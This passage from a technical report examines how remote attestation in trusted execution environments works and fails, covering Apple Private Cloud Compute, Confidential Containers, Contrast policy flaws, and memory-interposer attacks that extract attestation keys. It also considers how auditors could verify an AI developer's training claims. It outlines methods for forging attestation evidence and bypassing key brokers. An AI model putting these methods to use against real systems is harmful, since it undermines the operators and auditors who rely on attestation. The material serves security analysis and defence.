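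The Security Guide also covers a much broader service than the 2024 announcement did. The chapters that ConductAtlas recorded include image generation, speech synthesis, analysis of home security video, and an agent that converses over a persistent connection. Apple originally promised that a node keeps no user data after it returns its response. The chapter on the conversational agent describes "bounded cross-request state", so some information must now pass from one request to the next.

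Another chapter explains transitive trust, in which nodes validate the attestations of other nodes on behalf of the user's device. A task that needs several nodes would be slow if the phone had to approve each of them. Instead, the phone can approve one node and rely on that node's logged software to apply the same rule to the rest. A bug in that software's checks would affect every device that relied on it.

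### Published source and running software

Apple publishes the source code for some security-critical components, under a license that limits its use, and keeps the rest closed. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned soon after the announcement that Apple's custom, proprietary technology would make outside audits considerably more complex. Apple does not offer reproducible builds, so a researcher can't compile the published source and reproduce the hash in the log.

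flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post on the Google expansion, argues that without reproducible builds nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what the nodes run. That is correct, though it leaves out the published images. Researchers can confirm which binaries the nodes run, because the hashes match. They then have to study machine code, which is slow, rather than source code. The post also says that Trail of Bits had already audited "the same stack" at WhatsApp. WhatsApp's virtual machines run on AMD processors and Apple's Google nodes on Intel ones, so those findings don't carry over directly, but Apple could still make the same kind of mistake about what to measure.

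Dittmar and colleagues found a case in which the source and the service differ. The published node code validates the signature on the longer-lived token. When the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros, the live service still accepted the request. They concluded that the check exists but that Apple hasn't switched it on. They also found that:

- one-time tokens worked between two and five times
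- the service accepted one-time tokens from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation says it verifies that the two tokens belong together
- each one-time token carries a salt that would let someone who also had the longer-lived token link a user's requests to each other, though Apple gives all the pieces only to the node that handles the request

None of this lets an outsider read anyone's prompts, and an attacker would still need valid one-time tokens. The first two findings mostly concern Apple's ability to limit abuse. But the signature check shows that reading the source, or even matching a measurement, isn't enough to know how a node behaves if a setting can turn off part of the code.

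*OpenPcc* (2026) instead proposes an open system for serving language models on commodity TEEs, which would let outsiders study the design without Apple's permission.

### One company at every step

Apple designs the chips in its Private Cloud Compute nodes, certifies the hardware, signs the server software, runs the log and writes the phone software that checks all of this. Each of these roles gives Apple a way to bypass the log.

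The most direct attack uses a false certificate. If Apple certified an identity key that it had generated on an ordinary computer, whoever held that key could sign evidence claiming any measurements, including those of a genuine release. The phone would find that release in the log and send its data. The log would look normal because it records only which software Apple released, and the false claim would be about what this machine runs.

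Apple's protections are procedural. An insider would need to get past people from three teams, an offline signing system, and a check for certificates issued outside the ceremonies. These protections are sound against a rogue employee or a thief but much weaker against Apple itself, acting deliberately or under a government order, because Apple runs the procedure and employs the teams. The outside observer and EY might notice, but neither is there to resist Apple's management. A ledger of certified machines would help more if outsiders could read it and match its entries to physical servers, because they could then spot a certificate with no matching server.

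Apple could also update iOS to drop the rule or add an exception, and most users install updates without question. Dittmar and colleagues independently confirmed that the iPhone and the Mac follow the published protocol, and they found the program that validates the nodes' evidence. But their tampering experiments changed the tokens rather than a node's evidence, so they don't show that a phone refuses an unlisted release. Researchers could test that with an altered node in the Virtual Research Environment, but they would have to repeat the test after each iOS update.

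## Confidential containers: a broker that releases keys after attestation

AWS runs both the machines that host Nitro Enclaves and KMS, the service that controls which enclaves get a secret. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, lets customers separate the two. A customer can rent servers from a cloud provider and keep secrets elsewhere, in a key broker that releases them only after checking evidence from the rented machine. The broker accepts evidence from several manufacturers' hardware.

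Confidential Containers builds on Kubernetes, which starts and manages programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs, and groups related containers into pods. Ordinarily, whoever administers a machine can read the memory of every pod on it. Confidential Containers instead uses an older project, Kata Containers, to run each pod in a confidential virtual machine, called the guest. The design treats the host, meaning the machine outside the guest and the people who run it, as a possible attacker.

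According to Confidential Containers, the project's broker software, Trustee, usually acts for the guest's owner. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, part of a guide to running GPU programs in confidential containers, lists the features that depend on attestation: downloading encrypted container images, logging in to private image registries, using "sealed" secrets, and letting a program request a secret directly.

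### Trustee's three services

Guests contact the Key Broker Service (KBS), a web server that stores secrets under three-part paths such as `training/dataset-key/v1`. The KBS makes the final decision on whether to release a secret. The Attestation Service verifies the hardware evidence. The Reference Value Provider Service supplies the measurements that the Attestation Service should accept. In standard remote attestation terms, the KBS is the relying party and the Attestation Service is the verifier.

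Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* explains how one service can handle different hardware. A separate driver for each kind of TEE verifies the signature on the evidence and converts the evidence to a common format. A policy engine then compares the converted evidence with the reference values, so policy writers don't have to parse each vendor's format.

*Attestation with Trustee* describes two programs in the guest that interact with Trustee. The Attestation Agent gets evidence from the hardware, and the Confidential Data Hub requests the secrets.

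### Request, challenge, attestation, response

The guest and the KBS exchange four messages before any secret moves. Slides by Samuel Ortiz show what each one contains:

1. Request: the guest sends the protocol version and any optional parameters.
2. Challenge: the KBS replies with a nonce and a cookie that identifies the session.
3. Attestation: the guest generates a temporary key pair, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and requests evidence with that hash in the report data. It sends the KBS the evidence and the public key.
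4. Response: the KBS passes the evidence to the Attestation Service. If the evidence is valid, the guest receives a signed token with the service's assessment and the guest's public key.

The guest then sends the token with its request for a secret. If the KBS grants the request, it encrypts the secret with a new symmetric key, encrypts that key to the guest's public key, and sends the guest both ciphertexts.

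The hash ties the evidence to this nonce and this key, so a host in the middle cannot substitute its own key or decrypt the secret.

This exchange protects the secret on its way to the guest, but it doesn't prove to the guest that the broker is the right one. A host could send the guest's traffic to its own broker, which would approve any evidence and return a secret the host already knows. If the guest then encrypted its checkpoints with that secret, the host could decrypt them. The guest therefore needs the real broker's certificate, in settings that the evidence covers.

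### One broker or two

The simplest arrangement is the background-check model, in which one Trustee installation does everything. The KBS forwards the raw evidence to the Attestation Service and applies its own policy to the result.

Trustee can also follow the passport model. The guest attests to one Trustee installation, receives a token, and takes it to a second KBS run by someone else. The second KBS only has to be configured to trust the key that signs the tokens. This suits a project in which several organizations contribute data, because each can keep its own decryption keys and rely on a shared attestation service instead of parsing evidence from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA itself.

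The drawback is that anyone with the token-signing key can sign a token for a guest that doesn't exist. Confidential DevHub's *Configure the Trustee operator* shows how an administrator creates this 256-bit elliptic-curve key, which Kubernetes stores as an ordinary secret next to the broker. An administrator who can read that secret could sign a token containing their own public key and a perfect assessment, then use it to collect secrets from every KBS that accepts the tokens, without needing a TEE.

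Like any passport result, a token saved next to a checkpoint wouldn't let a later reader repeat the check.

### How policies decide who gets which secret

Trustee first applies an attestation policy to decide whether the guest is in an acceptable state, then a resource policy to decide whether a guest in that state may have a particular secret.

A sample attestation policy in Red Hat's *Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, a Korean page about configuring Trustee, scores the guest on a scale from a draft IETF standard, where lower is better. The software score starts at 33 and drops to 3 if the guest's launch measurement is on the list of reference values. The hardware score starts at 97 and drops to 2 if the platform's security version is on its list. A guest that matches neither list keeps its starting scores, and a resource policy can refuse it.

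These scores can't distinguish one customer program from another. Guests normally start from the same general-purpose image and download their containers afterwards, so a payroll program and a training program have the same launch measurement. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) makes a similar point about the hardware's signature, which proves that the measurements came from a genuine platform but isn't enough to establish trust in the workload.

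Confidential Containers gets around this with a file of settings called init-data, which the host passes to the guest at launch. The file includes an agent policy, which lists what the host may ask the guest to do, such as which containers to start. The host puts the file's hash in a field of the evidence that the guest can't change (HOSTDATA on AMD hardware, MRCONFIGID on Intel TDX). A resource policy can require a specific hash, or check individual settings, before the broker releases the training program's key.

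The host could write any hash in the field, but the KBS won't release the secret if the hash is for a permissive policy. If the host writes the approved hash and then supplies a different policy, the software in the guest detects the mismatch.

By default, Trustee refuses any client without valid TEE evidence. NVIDIA's test procedure uses this to check that a new installation works. A client outside a TEE asks for a secret and should get "Access denied by policy". But any program in a genuine TEE can produce valid evidence, so the owner still has to load reference values and write a policy for each important secret.

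### Evidence from the GPU

The guest's evidence describes the virtual machine, but large models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own firmware and memory. NVIDIA's GPUs can run in a confidential mode and sign evidence about themselves. NVIDIA's guide requires the guest to prove the state of the CPU and the GPU to the verifier before it receives a secret.

The protocol doesn't change. The guest includes evidence for both the virtual machine and the GPU in its attestation message, the Attestation Service checks each with its own driver, and the resource policy can require both to pass. The owner then depends on two manufacturers, since Intel or AMD vouches for the virtual machine and NVIDIA vouches for the GPU.

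The guest, not the GPU, makes the temporary key. The measured software in the guest also collects the GPU's evidence and manages the connection to the GPU, so that evidence is only as useful as the software is trustworthy. For a checkpoint, a developer would need to save both the CPU's and the GPU's evidence. With only the CPU's, a later reader would learn which program signed the weights but would have to trust that the program had refused an unprotected GPU.

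### A signing key from the broker

A company could put one long-lived signing key in the KBS and release it to every approved training guest. Readers would need only one public key, which would stay the same when a guest restarted or moved to another machine. Trustee releases any bytes the owner has stored, whereas AWS KMS releases key material in a form its policy controls.

A signature from this key shows that the signer had the key and suggests that the broker once trusted someone who had it. It doesn't identify the guest or the software that made the signature. The signature may not have come from a guest at all, because whoever put the key in the broker may have kept a copy.

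Contrast, the Edgeless Systems product for confidential containers, illustrates how many people can end up with such a key. Contrast has its own broker, the Coordinator, which derives a "workload secret" for each program from a secret seed. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package* collects the product's published flaws. One entry, from 2025, lists who is supposed to be able to get these secrets:

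- the Coordinator, which can derive all of them
- the Contrast Initializer, a program in the guest that receives only its own
- the holder of the seed, who can derive all of them
- the workload's owner, who can change the Coordinator's list of approved software.

The flaw added more people to this list because the Initializer, at its default logging level, wrote the secret to the Kubernetes logs. According to GitLab, this exposed the secret to anyone allowed to read the pod's logs and to others with access to the log storage, "most notably, the cloud provider". If a program had used its workload secret to sign files, the cloud provider could have signed files with it too.

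Even without the leak, the workload's owner could get the secret. GitLab notes that applications meant to exclude the owner can't use workload secrets. A model's developer normally owns the training workload, so an auditor who doesn't trust the developer would gain little from a signature made with a key like this.

### A signing key made in the guest

A program in the guest can instead generate its own signing key and ask the Attestation Agent for evidence that covers the public key. It shouldn't sign with the temporary key from the Trustee exchange, which is meant for receiving secrets. The evidence ties each signature to one measured environment, and nobody has to store the signing key in a broker.

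| Who might misuse the key | Key from the broker | Key made in the guest |
|---|---|---|
| The broker's operator | Can copy it, or release it to other software | Has no copy |
| Whoever created the key | May have kept a copy | The measured program created it |
| An attacker who takes over one guest | Can sign as every guest that shares the key | Can sign as that guest |
| Someone who runs a different build | Gets the key if the policy accepts the build | Gets a different key, with different evidence |

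The main inconvenience is that the key disappears when the guest stops. A training run that lasts months may restart many times, and each restart adds another key and another set of evidence for readers to check, though software can do the checking.

Saving the key to a disk would avoid the extra evidence but introduce new risks. GitLab lists a 2025 flaw in Contrast's encrypted storage that let a malicious host supply a specially prepared disk. The guest would open the disk without an error and encrypt its secrets with a key the attacker knew. A program that saved its signing key there would have exposed it to the host.

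A broker can still help with a guest-made key by signing a certificate for it, as Contrast does for connections between pods. According to Edgeless Systems, the Initializer sends the guest's evidence to the Coordinator, which checks it against a list of permitted policies and then issues a certificate. If signed files used the same approach, a reader would need to recognize only one authority. But that authority could certify a key that never belonged to a guest, so a reader who doesn't trust it also needs the original evidence.

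### What the broker's operator can do

Trustee's operator can read the secrets it stores and change its policies and reference values. Either power lets the operator give a secret to the wrong software without attacking the hardware. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* describes a relying party that fetches secrets from a separate key management service, so the broker need not store them permanently. The broker still handles each secret as it passes through, and an operator who controls the broker's policy can send the secret elsewhere.

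The owner should therefore run the broker outside the cloud provider's control, such as on their own server, a trusted third party's, or another TEE. Any of these protects the owner from the provider, but not all of them protect an auditor from the owner. If a model's developer runs the broker, a key release record shows only that the developer's service approved the developer's own software.

NVIDIA warns that the standard installation file for version 0.21.0 of Trustee, the broker software, downloads whichever images are currently labeled "latest", which may not be version 0.21.0. Its guide gives the exact hashes to use instead. An operator who doesn't use them may be unable to tell later which version approved a particular guest.

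Running the broker in a TEE lets outsiders attest it, but they also have to check that they have reached the right instance. Contrast's Coordinator runs in a TEE, and a flaw disclosed in 2025 allowed an attacker to impersonate it. The attacker could start a genuine Coordinator with a valid manifest (the list of approved software) but their own secret seed, then redirect the workload owner's network traffic to it. According to GitLab, owners were at risk if they didn't compare the Coordinator's root certificate with one they already trusted, and Contrast's command-line tool didn't do this by default when setting a new manifest. The attacker could then issue certificates under their own root and recover the secrets of any workload deployed afterwards.

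The real Coordinator's secrets stayed safe. The owner had reached the right program in the right environment, but it held the wrong secret. The owner can't detect this from a measurement, because copies of the same program have the same measurement whatever secrets they hold.

### The image that the policy missed

On August 24, 2026, Edgeless Systems published an advisory titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions". Sardar and colleagues list the flaw's severity as critical, between 9.0 and 10.0 out of 10. They credit Markus Rudy with finding it, and Songbo Bu and Muhammad Usama Sardar with finding it independently.

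The flaw affects the link between the evidence and the program that actually runs. The hardware measures the guest's startup software and signs the hash of the agent policy. The Kata agent, a program inside the guest, enforces the policy whenever the host asks it to start a container. The policy is supposed to contain the hash of each approved container image. The evidence therefore covers the program indirectly, and only if each of these steps works.

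Contrast's command-line tool writes these policies automatically. Edgeless Systems says the tool reads the customer's Kubernetes files, records the hash of each container's image, and combines this information with a fixed set of rules. The rules should make the agent reject a different image or a changed runtime configuration. According to the advisory's title, the resulting policies didn't catch every substitution.

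In the cases they missed, the host could start a different program without changing the evidence the customer expected. The guest would have the right startup software, and the policy's hash would be on the Coordinator's list because the policy was the customer's own. The Coordinator would certify the guest's key, and the substituted program could use it. An attacker wouldn't need to steal a key, forge evidence or relay anything, because the attestation would cover too little of what the guest was running.

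This differs from the relay weakness that Edgeless Systems had disclosed in July. Sardar and colleagues include both in their case against attestation during the TLS handshake. But a better handshake wouldn't have helped here, because the policy would have permitted the wrong image no matter when the evidence arrived.

Other flaws that year came from the same source. In April, GitLab's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026) reported that Contrast's policies didn't properly restrict requests to copy files into the guest. A malicious host could overwrite security-critical files, which the advisory calls "a full guest takeover". On August 20, four days before the image advisory, Huber (2026) announced *CVE-2026-77176*, a flaw in Kata Containers' own policy generator, on behalf of the project's vulnerability team. The generator didn't check storage settings strictly enough, so a host could supply content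 of its choice to a container. In a training job, that content might be the data or the configuration.

*Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, a slide deck from the 2025 open-source conference FOSDEM, ended with the remark that policy is "maybe not fully adequate" for this purpose. The 2026 flaws support that view. A policy has to anticipate every harmful request a host could make, while a hash check on the program fails if a single byte changes.

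Fixing the policy generator protects only new deployments. Suppose a guest signed a checkpoint in July 2026 under a policy with the image flaw. The signature and evidence will still verify in 2029, but they won't show whether the host had substituted the program. A reader can at least check whether the policy had the flaw if the developer saved its full text, but not if the developer saved only the hash.

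Nitro Enclaves avoid this problem because the customer's application is part of the enclave image, so replacing the application changes the measurement. The same approach would work for Confidential Containers if the owner built the containers into the guest's startup image. But the owner would then need a new image and new reference values for every change to the program, and Kubernetes users generally expect to start any container without rebuilding the guest it runs in.

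## Attacks that extract the hardware's own attestation key

The flaws in Contrast's policies did not make the hardware's attestation false, since the chip had correctly measured a guest whose policy allowed too much. In 2025, two groups of researchers found ways to forge the attestation itself with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker who steals the platform's attestation key can impersonate any program, whereas stealing a program's own key only allows them to impersonate that program.

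### A weakness in server memory encryption

A program in a TEE keeps most of its data in the server's ordinary memory modules, and the processor encrypts the data before sending it there. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness of this encryption to Intel's effort to extend SGX from the 512 MB it could protect on personal computers to 1 TB on servers. The server chips therefore use a simpler, deterministic method, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. They also lack the older chips' protection against altered or replayed memory.

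An attacker who can watch the traffic between the processor and memory can then recognize a value they have seen before without decrypting it. To watch this traffic, they need an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, so they must be able to open the server.

WireTap and TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observe memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters memory addresses so that the processor gives access to memory it should protect.

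| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, DDR4 memory | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, DDR5 memory |
| Access | Physical access to the server | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access to the server |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
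| Result on Intel | The machine's attestation key | The machine's provisioning key, and free reading and writing of SGX memory | The machine's certification key |
| Result on AMD | – | A bypass of attestation | Signing keys belonging to software in the virtual machine |

SecurityWeek reports that WireTap's interposer uses second-hand electronics. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, the researchers extracted a machine's key within 45 minutes.

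The Battering RAM interposer costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The researchers' conference abstract, reposted by the blog cysecstream (2026), explains that the interposer acts while the server is running. It therefore gets past the startup checks that Intel and AMD added after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team. The bypass worked on fully updated AMD machines, but the researchers don't claim in the abstract to have extracted AMD's attestation key.

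TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, was the first such attack on DDR5, the newer type of server memory. Earlier work had put the cost of a setup like this at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from an Intel machine labeled "UpToDate", which is Intel's status for a platform with all its security patches. On AMD they obtained only keys that OpenSSL was using inside a virtual machine. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where they can be reached from the memory bus.

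### How the vendors classified the attacks

Intel considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside the protection its memory encryption offers and doesn't plan to issue a CVE for them. It cites a 2021 publication that already excluded attackers with physical access. Intel takes the same position on the later TEE.fail attack in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

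Intel's fifth-generation Xeon chips and some Xeon 6 chips have an optional mode that protects the integrity of memory, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect addresses. Intel doesn't claim that this mode stops an attacker who only observes memory traffic.

The vendors' position is consistent, since both told customers in advance that physical security depended on the data center. Chuang and colleagues direct their criticism at how people use the chips. Many blockchain projects let anyone join with a home machine that passes attestation, and they adopt TEEs so that users don't have to trust whoever runs the machine.

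Severity scores are a poor guide here because WireTap and TEE.fail have no CVEs. The vendors ruled both attacks out of scope, although forged evidence defeats every attested TLS design, including those that resist relays. Sardar and colleagues compare the two attacks with the relay flaw in attested TLS, which scores 7.5, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing, but the missing scores don't show that the two attacks do less damage.

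### What a thief can do with the key

An attacker who steals an Intel machine's certification key can use it to certify their own attestation key, then sign quotes on any computer, even one without a TEE.

Such a quote passes every step of verification. Its certificates lead to Intel's root, and its measurement matches the reference value because the thief copied that value into the quote. Its report data contains the hash of whatever public key the thief chose. An RA-TLS client would accept the thief's server, and a key broker would encrypt its secrets to the thief's key. An auditor would see apparent proof that an approved training program had signed a checkpoint, even though the program had never run.

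An attacker who extracts the hardware's attestation key can forge evidence containing any checkpoint hash. Putting the hash in the evidence therefore doesn't protect the checkpoint, as it would if only the program's signing key were stolen. An old claimed date doesn't help either, because Intel quotes contain no timestamp, so a quote forged in 2029 can pass for one from 2026.

Chuang and colleagues tested what this means for systems already in use. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem, uses TDX to keep its machine operators from seeing or exploiting users' transactions. A malicious operator with forged evidence could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

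Intel's certificate identifies the chip that the key came from, so the thief can claim to be running any software, but only on that chip. The registries of machines rely on this limit.

### AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, without physical access

AMD ties each chip's attestation key to its firmware version by hashing a secret seed repeatedly, with more rounds for older firmware. Someone who compromises old firmware can't reverse the hash to get the key for a newer version.

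The scheme fails if the seed itself leaks. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it using only software from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on AMD's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. They found that AMD had protected the storage holding the seed against reading but not properly against writing, and used this weakness to recover the seed. With it they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions released after the seed was extracted.

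The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its stored firmware. Anyone who runs the server has both, and confidential computing is meant to keep such a person out, so AMD can't dismiss this as a physical attack. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan. They reported the first part to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April.

### NVIDIA's evidence, borrowed from another computer

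Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers in TDX virtual machines. They presented a forged TDX quote alongside genuine NVIDIA evidence from a different computer, which they passed off as their own. This let them pass both attestations while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU.

The trick works because only the measured software in the virtual machine connects the CPU's evidence to the GPU's. Intel's documentation for Trust Authority, its verification service, describes collecting the two pieces of evidence independently and forwarding the GPU's to NVIDIA for checking. Once the thief has forged the evidence about that software, nothing reliable connects the GPU to the job.

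An IETF draft defines a combined attestation result for a TDX virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, for relying parties that must know the two belong together. Whether this would stop the substitution depends on which evidence links them. If only the CPU's evidence does, an attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the link too.

The same problem affects any rule that requires signatures from two vendors, such as Apple's rule for its nodes in Google Cloud. The second signature adds independent protection only if the attacker can't get it from an honest machine.

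### Exposure across the four systems

| System | Who can open the machine | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS on SGX or TDX | Whoever runs the server, and anyone who buys one | Intel |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS | AWS |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers | Apple and the companies whose buildings it uses | Apple |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, Google servers | Google | Intel, NVIDIA and Google, with Apple's ledger of machines |
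| Confidential Containers | The cloud provider, or the customer on its own premises | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA for GPUs |

RA-TLS and Confidential Containers are the most exposed if the verifier accepts any genuine chip, because an attacker can buy a server, take as long as needed to extract its key, and use the key against a service that runs somewhere else.

Buying a machine does not help an attacker against AWS's or Apple's own servers, because neither company vouches for that machine. The remaining threats are insiders and the company itself, which could sign false evidence without an interposer.

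Rezabek et al. (2026) observe that in an ordinary cloud, one company typically owns the hardware, manages the host and operates the virtual machine, or separate companies do so under legally enforceable contracts with each other. An auditor worried about the company itself cannot accept that arrangement, though a customer worried about outsiders can.

### Revocation and platform updates

Intel or AMD can revoke a compromised machine's certificate, but only after someone discovers the key theft and reports it. The machine attacked in TEE.fail kept its "UpToDate" status, so a verifier checking the usual lists would have had no warning.

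Updates work well when they fix the vulnerability. *SGX.fail*, a study of earlier attacks on SGX, credits Intel's design with an unusual ability to recover from a compromise: Intel issues new microcode, and machines then attest under the new version. Verifiers can refuse evidence from the old version, so keys stolen earlier become useless. But Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the memory encryption engine. An attacker who still has the machine can therefore install the update and extract the new key. On EPYC Milan, a machine stays compromised even after the attacker no longer has it, because the leaked seed yields the keys for every later version.

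Revocation also creates a problem for stored evidence. Suppose Intel revokes a server's certificate in 2028, and the server's key appears to have signed evidence for a checkpoint in 2026. The revocation date doesn't show when the key was stolen. Rejecting the evidence may discard an honest record, and accepting it may admit a forgery, unless something outside the evidence proves that it existed before the theft.

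### Registries of known machines

If an attack requires physical access, a verifier can check where the machine is as well as what it runs. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that blockchain projects began moving toward such checks after TEE.fail. The researchers consider a list of specific approved processors the stricter option.

According to Sakurai, AMD can issue a cloud provider its own signing key, derived from a seed that AMD manages for that provider. The key then identifies the provider in each attestation report. AMD appears to intend this only for cloud companies. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner of Intel machines sign each machine's identifier.

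In *Proof of Cloud*, the virtual machine's evidence authenticates a key in a TPM on the host, and the cloud provider certifies that the TPM is its own. In the paper's measurements, a quote took about 550 milliseconds from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, keeps an append-only registry that matches chips to physical locations. Members may witness a machine in person or fit it with a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must approve each addition.

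### TEE Anchor

Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposed TEE Anchor in September 2026 as a cheaper alternative that works with chips from several vendors. An organization endorses its own machines with ordinary X.509 certificates:

1. An administrator obtains a machine's evidence or vendor certificate, verifies it against the vendor's root, and reads the chip's unique identifier.
2. The organization signs a certificate containing the identifier and the type of TEE, and publishes it.
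3. A verifier first checks the machine's evidence in the usual way.
4. The verifier then checks the organization's certificate and confirms that it names the same chip.

The organization can revoke its certificate at once when it sells a machine or suspects a compromise, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

A key that an attacker extracts from their own server won't pass the fourth step, because the vendor has certified that key for a different chip. On AMD, the chip identifier is a field in the report and a forger can write anything there, so the verifier can't rely on that field alone. The verifier can catch the forgery by looking up AMD's certificate for the chip that the report names, because the forger's signature won't match that chip's key.

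Sakurai's prototype supports SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, CCA. Over at least 200 runs each, the extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds to ordinary verification on TDX, an increase of 36 percent. On SGX, with a remote Microsoft service as the verifier, it added about 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5 percent. Issuing a certificate took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. The CCA results came from an emulator because no production hardware was available.

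Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor mitigates diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS. The argument about diversion is good, because the client learns whose machine it has reached. For relays, Sakurai assumes that the software's key can leak only through a physical attack. But a memory bug like Heartbleed can leak the key even if the machine is physically secure, and TEE Anchor doesn't prevent this.

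### When the operator is the party under suspicion

Every location check depends on someone's assurance that the machine is safe from tampering. Sakurai states that the scheme does not cover attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, and that its guarantee depends on trusting that organization's physical security.

This scheme is reasonable for a bank that wants to know it has reached its own servers, but it fails when an auditor uses it to check an AI developer that trains on its own hardware. The developer could endorse a server, attach an interposer to it, extract the key and forge evidence of a training run that never happened. The chip identifiers would match at every step, and the developer's certificate would prove only that the server belonged to the developer.

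If the developer rents its servers, the endorsement comes from the cloud provider instead, but the provider may also be an investor in the developer or a close commercial partner.

An outside inspector could instead run the TEE Anchor certificate authority, since the design lets any organization issue endorsements. One visit would not be enough, because the WireTap attack took less than an hour. Seals or tamper switches would be needed between visits, and the inspector would need assurance that nobody had extracted the key before the first visit. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's platform keys when it enters service, which SGX supports.

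Checking an operator depends on testimony from people the operator doesn't employ. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's witnesses and votes provide that testimony, though Sakurai considers them a burden that TEE Anchor avoids.

A better memory encryption engine would remove much of the need for such testimony, but as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one. On an EPYC Milan server, the inspector would have to control the firmware as well as seal the case, because the developer's own administrators normally have all the access that Shen and Qin's attack requires.

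## Published systems that sign training results from attested environments

Researchers have built several prototypes that attest the training of AI models. NVIDIA and IBM already use a simpler method for the models they publish, signing the finished files without a TEE.

### A company's signature on finished files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a library for signing models. Google (2025) announced the library's first stable version together with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature format. The signer hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which converts text into the units the model reads). The signer then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it.

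The signer can use a company certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, a set of services for signing software. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider and gets a certificate that ties a key to that identity. A public log called Rekor records the signature. The signer has no long-lived key that someone could steal and use to sign files years later.

According to Sigstore's *Security model*, users can verify that the distributors of their software are who they claim to be. For IBM's Granite models, the expected identity is an IBM email address, and IBM also runs the identity provider. This check is enough to detect a tampered download, but an auditor who doubts IBM learns little from it.

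The signature doesn't show which program produced the weights or what data it used. Google says the method works if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. Sharif notes in an Internet-Draft on AI attestation that Sigstore doesn't cover the provenance of training data. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add metadata about data sources and hardware to the format, but this metadata would still be the developer's own claim.

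Google also claims too much when it says that the public log makes split-view attacks impossible, so that every user gets the same model. Someone still has to compare what different users see, as with Apple's log for Private Cloud Compute. Of the four deployed designs, Apple's is the closest to OpenSSF signing, but Apple's phones also check evidence from the server, which OpenSSF signing has no equivalent for.

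### Attesting the model's hash

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built an early system that attests training itself. It runs PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, inside an SGX enclave with Gramine, and works as follows:

1. The enclave reads the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings, and hashes the files as it loads them.
2. It trains the model.
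3. It writes a short record that identifies the trained model by its hash and ties it to the hashes of the inputs.
4. It puts the hash of this record in the report data and requests a quote.

The enclave never makes a signing key. The platform's own signature covers the result, as it does when a Nitro enclave puts a file's hash in `user_data`.

To verify the record later, a reader also needs the quote, Intel's certificates from the period and a list of acceptable enclave measurements. Laminator's list also specifies what each enclave may attest to, so an enclave approved for measuring a model's accuracy can't attest to its training. A plain list of reference values doesn't impose this restriction.

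Laminator can't use a GPU. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to large language models with a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The quote covers the type of operation, the requester's challenge, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. The record also includes the GPU's own attestation token. TDX has only 64 bytes of report data, so an implementation has to reduce these values to a single hash, and an archive has to keep the values themselves.

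Large training datasets usually stay on disk, which the machine's operator controls. If the program hashed the dataset only once, at the start, the operator could alter a record before the program read it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when training reads it. But training reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order.

Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a multiset hash. It turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, and a record that training reads twice counts twice. Each number also depends on the record's position in the dataset, so the product changes if the disk returns record 7 when the program requested record 3.

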